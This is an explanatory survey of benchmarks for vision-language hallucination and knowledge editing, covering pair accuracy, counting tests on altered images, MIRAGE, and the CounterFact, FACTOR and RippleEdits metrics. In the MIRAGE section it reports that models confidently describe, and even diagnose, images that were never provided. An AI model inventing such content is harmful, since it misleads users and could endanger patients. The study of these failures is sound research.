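Pair accuracy gives very little credit for guessing. Suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for the original picture and "no" for the altered one, and that a program ignores both pictures and says "yes" with probability q. Its expected question accuracy is 50% whatever the value of q, but its chance of getting both right is

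q × (1 − q).

This is 25% at most, for a coin toss, and zero for a program that always says "yes", a habit that POPE's F1 rewards.

GPT-4V answered 67.58% of the questions correctly but only 31.42% of the pairs. Random guessing got 15.60% of the pairs (some questions have more than two versions), and 13 of the 15 models did worse. A model can score below random guessing if it tends to give the same answer to both versions.

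Part of GPT-4V's drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a model gets each question right 67.58% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both halves of a pair right 46% of the time and all three versions of a triple right 31% of the time. GPT-4V got 79.56% on the questions classed as easy and 38.37% on the hard ones, which are about edited images. This gap is better evidence that the edits matter.

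Guan and colleagues also sort the failures by cause. If a model answers correctly for the original image and repeats that answer for the edited one, they attribute the failure to the prior. If its answer changes but is still wrong, they attribute the failure to vision. They attributed 22% of GPT-4V's failures to the prior, 46% to vision and 32% to a mixture or an unclear cause. The rule is rough, since a model that misses a small edit will also repeat its answer, but the results don't support the idea that the prior caused most of GPT-4V's errors.

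### Counting legs, stripes and chess pieces

A yes-or-no question such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" may also suggest the wrong answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, therefore asked mostly neutral counting questions. They tested five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on seven kinds of picture.

| Subject | Example of an alteration | Mean accuracy, % |
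|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a mammal | 2.12 |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that really do differ | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
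| Mean | | 17.05 |

All five models scored 100% on a set of 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, 75.70% of answers matched what the prior (or, for the grids, the surrounding pattern) would suggest. The overall mean score of 17.05% slightly overstates performance on altered pictures, because the questions about illusions are yes-or-no and half of those pictures are unaltered. The mean for the other six subjects is 11.4%.

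In the same study, the models were also asked directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", or an equivalent question for the other subjects. They answered correctly for all of the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones. Averaging the two gives about 63%, but pair accuracy can't exceed 25.11%.

Vo and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, but accuracy rose by just 1.87 points. This small gain makes it less likely that the models saw the fifth leg, took it for a flaw in the picture, and answered "four" for the real animal. Removing the background raised accuracy much more, from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that a familiar scene makes the usual answer more likely.

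GPT-4.1 improved from 9.52% to 60.81% on animals after the researchers showed it a four-legged and a five-legged example and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. But every altered animal in the set has one extra leg, so a model could use this hint to answer "five" without counting.

### When the picture overrides the prior

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, which contains 575 pairs of pictures about colour and 877 about size. It is separate from CounterFact, which contains only text. To make a colour pair, the researchers find a picture of an object with a well-known colour, such as a red strawberry on a white background, and change its hue to one that a model rates as unlikely, such as blue. For size, they rescale two objects so that, for example, a fly is larger than a strawberry.

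They then ask two kinds of question, one about the picture and one about the world. For the altered version, the answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is "blue", but the answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is "red" whatever the picture shows. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the question's wording sets the conflict policy. Accuracies are percentages.

| Model and task | "This", altered picture | "Most", altered picture | "Most", ordinary picture |
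|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, colour | 81.74 | 37.91 | 84.17 |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 82.16 | 32.16 | 89.51 |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 83.65 | 47.48 | 87.13 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 94.01 | 23.15 | 96.64 |

The models usually described the altered picture correctly, but it also led them to give wrong answers about strawberries in general. An answer that most strawberries are blue is a factual error caused by the image, since the same models usually answered correctly when shown an ordinary picture. Text models face a similar conflict when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training.

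Golovanevsky and colleagues traced the conflict inside LLaVA-Next by converting the results of its intermediate layers into words. When the question was about most strawberries, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and late layers, then gave way to "blue" near the end. They could also push a model towards the picture by adding a correction to its internal state:

correction = average of (state after the "this" question − state after the "most" question).

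This changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from matching the model's prior to matching the picture, so the model usually already contained the information needed for the answer that matched the picture.

Models follow the picture when judging colour but rely on their prior when counting legs. One likely reason is that colour covers the whole object, whereas counting requires the model to find each part. The white backgrounds may also help, since the models Vo and colleagues tested improved considerably when the background was removed. A model's reliance on its prior depends heavily on the task, so a result for one kind of alteration is weak evidence about another.

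### A strong prior or poor vision

Vo and colleagues tested whether the image encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, captures an animal's extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71% on the same pictures, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

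Another part of the experiment weakens this conclusion. On images of four or five plain rectangles, for which the model has no particular prior, the classifier scored 99.42% and the full model only 65.52%. So the model often failed to use what its encoder had detected, even without a conflicting prior. The prior probably reduced accuracy further on the animal images, but this model was also bad at counting.

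In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) try to limit the problem by keeping most counts small. Their dataset has 554 pairs of generated pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Models choose among four possible counts. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the alterations are easy to see.

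When the models answered wrongly on altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong options at random. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to cause this pattern, because the usual count still made up about 74% of errors on open questions.

The best evidence that models relied on a prior comes from comparing removed parts with added ones. When the researchers removed a part, such as one of four legs, models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with only 22% to 36% when the researchers added parts. Poor vision could easily make a model miss an added leg, but it is a much less plausible explanation for counting a leg that isn't there.

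Vision still matters, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% for counts of two to 20% for counts of seven or more. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four of them reason before answering raised average accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Newer models

Alzahrani and colleagues tested two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Both did worse on altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. These tests ran with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores somewhat.

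The results page for ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a family of models from 2026, lists percentage scores on Vo and colleagues' test, HallusionBench, and CountBench, which tests ordinary counting.

| Model | Vo and colleagues' test | HallusionBench | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 68 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 69.9 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 67.7 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 65.3 | 90.3 |

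The four models score within five points of one another on HallusionBench and within seven on ordinary counting, but their scores on altered pictures differ by up to 56 points. A model can therefore count ordinary objects well and still fail when the count is unusual. This failure isn't inevitable for current models, since Seed2.0 Pro got more than three-quarters of the questions about altered pictures right.

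ByteDance has an interest in these comparisons, and its models may have trained on similar pictures. Its figure for GPT-5.2 is plausible, because Vo and colleagues measured 30.72% for the earlier GPT-5. ByteDance doesn't state which accuracy measure it used for HallusionBench, so its scores on that benchmark don't show how far models have advanced since GPT-4V.

Showing a model the original picture for comparison doesn't remove the problem. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 saw the original and altered versions together, under neutral labels. GPT-5 answered 26.7% of counting questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 28.5%, and nearly all their errors matched their prior expectations. The comparison had raised GPT-5's score by 11.6 points. On questions about whether something was present, GPT-5 was right 65.0% of the time.

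### Questions with the image withheld

A more drastic test of whether a model uses the image is to leave the image out. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models with no picture attached. The right response is to point out that the image is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent image in over 60% of cases on average, without expressing any doubt. When the prompts included instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

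These are extreme object hallucinations, because nothing in the input could have caused them. They could also do harm. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were not provided, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined, including melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might still give a confident diagnosis.

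Asadi and colleagues also ran six established benchmarks without their images or videos and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the images, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This overstates how much they could work out from the text, since the formula includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model with 70% accuracy would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random whenever the image was missing. The paper's counts also don't fit its claim that the score exceeded 50% in every case, since Gemini 3 Pro's scores work out at 47% on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark.

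GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of MicroVQA's five-option questions correctly without the images, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. It scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so the usual check, which does exactly that, may miss some questions that don't need an image. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored the frontier models and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers. POPE has less of this problem, since models did little better than chance without its images.

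To correct for this, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below chance, which is possible because the filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. The filtered scores are useful for comparing those three models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they aren't estimates of the models' visual ability.

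A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor might guess a diagnosis from a patient's history and then confirm it on the scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges this and treats a comparison of answers with and without the image as only indirect evidence of what the model relied on. Altered pictures are more informative because a model that uses the image should change its answer when the image changes.

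### From altered pictures to ordinary photographs

As with DASH-B, the failure rate on altered pictures does not measure how often a model errs in everyday use. If one dog in 1,000 had a number of legs other than four, a model that always answered "four" would be right about 99.9% of dogs but wrong about every picture altered to show a different number. Relying on the prior is often sensible, especially when a leg is hidden or the photograph is blurred, and a model that counted every apparent extra leg might do worse on real photographs.

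Image generators drew many of these pictures and can leave visual traces that ordinary photographs lack. The generators have priors too. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four. People therefore checked the pictures and rejected the faulty ones, so the final set depends partly on what the generators could draw.

Reliance on prior expectations matters most when the task is to find something unusual, as in medical scans and factory inspection. *Seeing What Is Actually There* includes altered medical and industrial images. When GPT-5 had the original image for comparison, it answered 86.3% of the industrial questions correctly but only 39.9% of the medical ones.

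## CounterFact: comparing a true and a false completion

Unlike the tests described so far, which vary the picture or the question, CounterFact tests what happens when someone changes the model itself. Meng and colleagues looked for where a GPT model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, and their experiments suggested layers in the middle of the network. They reasoned that if the fact is stored there, rewriting some of the weights in those layers (the numbers a model learns in training) should change it.

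The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table that maps a subject to facts about it. ROME finds the table output that would lead the model to the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the subject retrieves that output, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

### Changing a fact or only a phrase

An edit can appear to work when the model has only learned to put a new word after one particular phrase. Meng and colleagues edited a model in two ways to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After they adjusted the attention weights in a late layer (attention carries information from one word to another), the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". But when prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it still described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the model called the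 tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

The usual test at the time, zsRE, was poor at detecting this difference. Its records contain true facts, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, so a model may already give the new answer a high probability before the edit. It also measures side effects on randomly chosen facts, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. On zsRE, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact was almost as good as ROME. The edits worked in 99.6% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.8% with ROME, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 23.2% with fine-tuning and 24.2% with ROME.

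CounterFact uses false facts because they are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. If the model gives them a higher probability than the true facts after an edit, the edit is probably the cause. CounterFact also tests closely related subjects, where side effects are most likely.

### What a record contains

The 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, 749 objects and about 34 kinds of relation. Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. The table shows record 1067 in full, from their appendix.

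| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Gazi University |
| Relation | Location of headquarters |
| True object | Ankara |
| Counterfactual object | Glasgow |
| Editing prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Paraphrase prompts | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighbourhood prompts | Ten similar sentences about TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (twice), the National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
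| Generation prompts | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" (three times); "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" (four times); "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" (three times) |

The counterfactual object is the false answer that the edit is meant to make the model give. A program chooses it by weighted random sampling from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so Ankara's replacement is another city rather than, for example, a language.

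The neighbouring subjects are other subjects in Wikidata, a public database of facts, that have the same true object. In this record they are organisations based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues expected a model to represent such subjects much as it represents Gazi University, so an imprecise edit could easily make the model place them in Glasgow too.

A model that has absorbed the edit should name streets and restaurants in Glasgow when it completes the generation prompts, even though none of them is a question about where the university is. Each prompt appears several times because the model chooses its words partly at random. For comparison, the record also includes Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the counterfactual object is true, in this case organisations that really are in Glasgow.

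### The scores

The three main scores require no generated text. For each prompt, the tester reads off the probabilities that the edited model gives to the true and the counterfactual object, here P(true) and P(false):

Efficacy score (ES) = share of editing prompts with P(false) > P(true)

Paraphrase score (PS) = share of paraphrase prompts with P(false) > P(true)

Neighbourhood score (NS) = share of neighbourhood prompts with P(true) > P(false)

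Each score has a companion measure, the average difference between the probabilities of the two completions. For the editing prompts, this measure is called efficacy magnitude and is the mean of P(false) − P(true).

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three shares:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS).

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the shares are 100.0%, 96.4% and 75.4%, so

S = 3 / (0.01000 + 0.01037 + 0.01326) = 89.2,

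which matches the published figure. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. Fine-tuning GPT-J, for example, gave shares of 100.0%, 96.6% and 10.3%. Their ordinary average is 69.0, but the overall score is only 25.5, because the edit also changed the answers for most of the neighbours.

These scores need only output probabilities, so they also work for models with a different internal design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used them on Mamba, a language model without attention layers. The scores' names vary between papers. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports its CounterFact results as reliability, generality and locality, where "reliability" means that the edit succeeded, not that a repeated measurement would give the same result.

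Two further scores do use generated text. Consistency compares the words in the model's continuations with those in the Wikipedia articles. Fluency is a weighted average, over pairs and triples of consecutive words, of the entropy

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k),

where f(k) is how often the pair or triple k occurs as a share of the total. It falls when the model repeats itself, as one edited model did by writing "medicine medicine medicine".

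### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. In the table, constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes. Shares are percentages and leads are in percentage points.

| Editing method | Overall score | Efficacy | Average lead | Paraphrase | Average lead | Neighbourhood |
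|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 75.4 |

All four methods succeeded almost every time on the editing prompt, so efficacy alone doesn't distinguish them. Edits made by constrained fine-tuning carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases, which suggests that the model often learned the prompt's wording rather than the fact. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better on paraphrases but cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%, though its side effects had barely shown on zsRE.

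ROME's neighbourhood score is 75.4%, meaning that the edited model prefers the false object for about a quarter of the neighbours. The unedited model already did so for about 22%, so ROME lowered the score by less than three points.

On paraphrases of the editing prompt, the model edited with ROME still nearly always preferred the false object, but by a much smaller margin. The share of cases in which it did so fell by only 3.6 points, while the false object's average lead over the true one fell by 35 points.

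Fifteen volunteers also read text from edited models, covering 50 false facts. When comparing ROME with constrained fine-tuning, they were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. ROME barely changed the automatic fluency score (626.6 before editing, 621.9 after), so that score doesn't seem to reflect some problems that readers notice.

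Text that scores well for consistency can contain made-up facts. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, a model edited with ROME wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, though the edit contained nothing about vaccines. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new facts that are probably false, and they advise against using language models as an authority on facts where mistakes matter.

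### A high score means that the model prefers the falsehood

Before editing, GPT-2 XL assigned the true object a higher probability than the false one on 77.8% of the editing prompts. After editing with ROME, it did so on almost none of them, and its efficacy score was 100.0%. A higher efficacy score on CounterFact means that the editing method was more successful and that the model is less truthful about the edited subjects.

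The overall score doesn't measure truthfulness, because it rewards falsehoods about the edited subjects and truths about their neighbours. An unedited model that always gives the true object a higher probability than the false one has a neighbourhood score of 100%, but its efficacy, paraphrase and overall scores are all zero. A model that prefers each object half of the time has an overall score of 50. Of the two unedited models in the study, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) preferred the truth more often than GPT-2 XL on every type of prompt, but its overall score was lower (23.6 against 30.5).

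### Reading the unedited rows as a knowledge test

The efficacy scores in the unedited rows can still serve as a simple test of knowledge if a lower score is read as better. GPT-2 XL preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases and GPT-J in 16.3%. Later papers on editing report the same baseline for other models, so the models can be compared. Meng and colleagues measured the first four models below, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026) measured the others in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

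| Unedited model | Parameters | False object preferred, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 25.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 23.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 12.8 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 46.4 |

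Within each family, larger models did better, as expected of a knowledge test. The figures are also repeatable. *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced a method for making thousands of edits, reports 22.2% for GPT-2 XL, 16.2% for GPT-J and 7.9% for Llama 3. Suresh and Hariharan report 22.1%, 15.7% and 7.8% for the same models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by today's standards.

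Phi-3 is the exception, scoring close to the 50% expected by chance. Suresh and Hariharan found that it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability where only one was correct. They believe their evaluation program worked properly, but a problem with the set-up seems more plausible than Phi-3 having so much less factual knowledge than GPT-2 Medium. They did find such a problem with Gemma 2. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, put a start-of-text marker before each answer, so the evaluation program read the wrong probabilities. A fault like this can also make a model look better than it is, because an efficacy score near zero would look like nearly perfect knowledge.

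Even a correct accuracy figure overstates how many facts a model has learned, because random guessing is right half of the time. If GPT-2 XL got every fact it had learned right and guessed at random on the rest, its 22.2% error rate would mean it had learned 55.6% of the facts (1 − 2 × 0.222). The same calculation gives 67.4% for GPT-J.

A model that doesn't know a fact can often use partial knowledge to choose correctly, rather than guessing at random. For example, a model that had never learned where Gazi University is might rate Ankara as more likely than Glasgow because "Gazi" looks Turkish. Istanbul would be a much harder false answer, but false answers are drawn at random rather than selected for difficulty.

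### Preferring the truth without stating it

As with "Seattle" and "Paris", CounterFact's true object can be more probable than the false one and still be less probable than a third word. The invented probabilities below are for a model's next word after "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", before and after a weak edit towards Glasgow.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
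| the | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Istanbul | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Turkey | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Ankara (true) | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Glasgow (counterfactual) | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| All others | 0.209 | 0.210 |

Before the edit, the model gives the true object, Ankara, 60 times the probability of the false one, Glasgow, so it passes the knowledge test. But always choosing the most probable next word produces "the", and sampling produces Istanbul four times as often as Ankara. After the edit, Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, so the edit counts as a success, although sampling still produces Istanbul far more often than either.

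The original results suggest that the margin between the true and false completions is often small. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object an average probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one. Even when the model completes a statement correctly, it spreads its probability widely. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly when it always took the most probable word, and the correct word's probability averaged only 27.0%.

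In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give a real case of a model that prefers the truth to some falsehoods but rarely states it. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder because BMW has an engine called the B58. Each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers have lower probabilities. The adjusted probabilities in the table correct for this by taking the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens.

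| Answer | Correct | Probability | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 |

A test in the style of CounterFact that compared "Volvo" with "Stellantis" would credit the model with the fact, and one that compared "Volvo" with "BMW" would not. In either case, the model's usual answer is "BMW". To avoid depending on one pair, Gekhman and colleagues compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

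K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

With two correct and four incorrect answers, there are eight pairs. "Volvo" scores higher than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. With the adjusted probabilities, "BMW Group" moves ahead of "Volvo" and K falls to 2/8. CounterFact's comparison is the special case with a single pair, so a change in the scoring rule could reverse the result.

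A model may also contain information that never appears in its answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the internal states of three models, then tested it on separate questions. For about 9% of the test questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Output probabilities would not reveal this, because an answer that never appears in so many samples must have a very low probability.

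An edited model can assign excellent probabilities and still generate unusable text. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the *AlphaEdit* experiments, with 2,000 edits to each model, and matched the published efficacy for Llama 3 almost exactly (99.3% against 98.9%). But the generated text was incoherent, with a consistency score of 3.4 instead of 32.4. This was partly due to a fault in the text-generation program. Replacing the program seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not determine whether another fault remained or the edits had damaged the models.

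### FACTOR: the same comparison as a test of factuality

FACTOR also compares the probabilities of true and false completions, but its purpose is to measure how prone an ordinary, unedited model is to factual errors. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built it as a way of turning any collection of factual text into a test:

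1. A program picks one sentence from a document as the true completion. Everything before it becomes the prompt.
2. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, writes false versions with small changes to who or what is involved, what happened, when or where, which person a pronoun refers to, or how two events are connected.
3. Other programs discard versions that don't clearly contradict the original or that read much less naturally.
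4. Three false versions remain, of different kinds where possible.

In one example, the true sentence states that a man became chief justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after his term in another post. One false version changes the year to 1987, another says he declined the job, and a third says he took it before his other term ended.

The model is correct on an item if the true completion has the highest value of

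log p(c | t) / |c|,

where t is the preceding text, c is a completion and |c| is its length in tokens. This is the logarithm of the length-adjusted probability in the Volvo example. FACTOR accuracy is the share of items the model gets right, so a higher score is better and guessing gets 25%.

Muhlgay and colleagues made three tests: one from Wikipedia (2,994 items), one from news articles (1,036) and one from experts' answers to questions (236). The best scores among models with up to 66 billion parameters were 58.0% on the Wikipedia test, 68.1% on the news test and 55.9% on the expert test. Larger models generally did better, and giving a model related Wikipedia passages raised its score on the Wikipedia test.

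Before any editing, GPT-J preferred the true object in 83.7% of CounterFact's comparisons, but it scored only 53.5% on FACTOR's Wikipedia test. Some of the difference arises because FACTOR has four options per item and CounterFact has two. If GPT-J knew some answers and guessed the rest, these scores would mean it knew 67% of the CounterFact items and 38% of the Wikipedia items. FACTOR is harder mainly because its false versions stay close to the truth, and telling 1985 from 1987 requires more exact knowledge than telling Ankara from Glasgow.

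The automatic method introduces some flaws. In a sample that Muhlgay and colleagues checked by hand, 97.6% of the false versions from Wikipedia contradicted the original, but only 87.4% were self-consistent. A model could reject some of the inconsistent ones by logic alone, such as one in which a couple divorces before marrying.

Muhlgay and colleagues also checked whether a model that scores the true completion higher goes on to write it. They gave GPT-J and OPT-66B the text up to the point where the true and false versions diverge, and let each model continue freely. They tested each model on 100 pairs where it had scored the true version higher and 100 where it had scored the false version higher, with three continuations per pair. Of these continuations, 59.5% for GPT-J and 54.3% for OPT-66B did not address the fact. The table gives the percentage of the remaining continuations that stated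 the fact correctly.

| Model | After preferring the true version | After preferring the false version | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 30.0 | 10.5 | 24.8 |
| OPT-66B | 46.6 | 4.6 | 38.8 |

GPT-J was much more likely to write a true statement when it had given the true version a higher probability than the false one, so the comparison measures something relevant. But even in those cases, when its text addressed the fact, it was wrong 70% of the time. The weights behind the averages imply that GPT-J gave the true version a higher probability in about 73% of all pairs, nearly three times the share of true statements in its text. One reason for the gap is that a free continuation can go wrong in many ways, while the comparison includes only one false alternative.

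The check also supports using FACTOR to compare models. OPT-66B had higher FACTOR accuracy than GPT-J (57.7% against 53.5%) and stated the facts correctly more often, although perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, slightly favoured GPT-J. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, which Muhlgay and colleagues chose because the two measures disagreed about them, so it is a weak basis for ranking others.

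## Tests of CounterFact: what its scores leave out

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about subjects similar to the edited one, but never include the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that leaving it out hides side effects of the edit. They used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. After the edit, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

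### Side effects that appear when the prompt mentions the edit

Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edit in front of every neighbourhood prompt. Suppose an edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. CounterFact tests the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is", and CounterFact+ tests "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". In both cases the model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The table shows the percentage of prompts passed. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers.

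| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, so the extra sentence alone causes some of the drop. Unedited GPT-J loses 20 points and GPT-J edited with ROME loses 46, so the edit accounts for about 26 of those points. The ranking of editing methods also reverses, and constrained fine-tuning has the fewest side effects on CounterFact+, although its edits often fail to carry over to paraphrases.

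The neighbourhood score also compares only two words, so it misses an edit that makes "Vatican" more probable along with "Rome". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore add a measure that covers the whole vocabulary:

NKL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P*(w)],

where P(w) and P*(w) are the probabilities of the next word w before and after the edit. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it is about 22 times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, while for constrained fine-tuning it grows by only a third. The extra sentence can't explain ROME's increase on its own, because the edited and unedited models read the same prompt.

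### Ripple effects

An edit can also change too little. If a footballer moves to a club abroad, his league and country of residence should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects and test six kinds of consequence. Their main example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

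- Logical generalisation: facts that follow directly from the edit also change. Carminowe, for instance, now has Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the model can combine the edit with a fact about the new object, such as the profession of Prince's sibling.
- Compositionality II: it can reach the edit from another subject, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records".
- Subject aliasing: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
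- Preservation: Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sibling.
- Relation specificity: his mother stays the same.

The RippleEdits benchmark has 4,000 edits according to the paper's breakdown, but 5,000 according to its abstract. Cohen and colleagues score only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. Even so, existing editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Accuracy was high on aliases, at least 86.8% in every setting. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of compositionality.

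The edited model also scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, which requires no reasoning because the model only has to keep its old answers about the edited subject's other properties. CounterFact doesn't test those properties, so this damage doesn't affect its scores.

The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. Its failures were also less harmful. On LLaMA, 71% were abstentions, compared with 45% for ROME, and fewer were wrong objects or unrelated text.

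A higher RippleEdits score means more true answers for the half of the edits that insert recent true facts. The other half insert false facts, as CounterFact does, so a model that scores higher by working out every consequence gives more false answers than one that changes a single answer.

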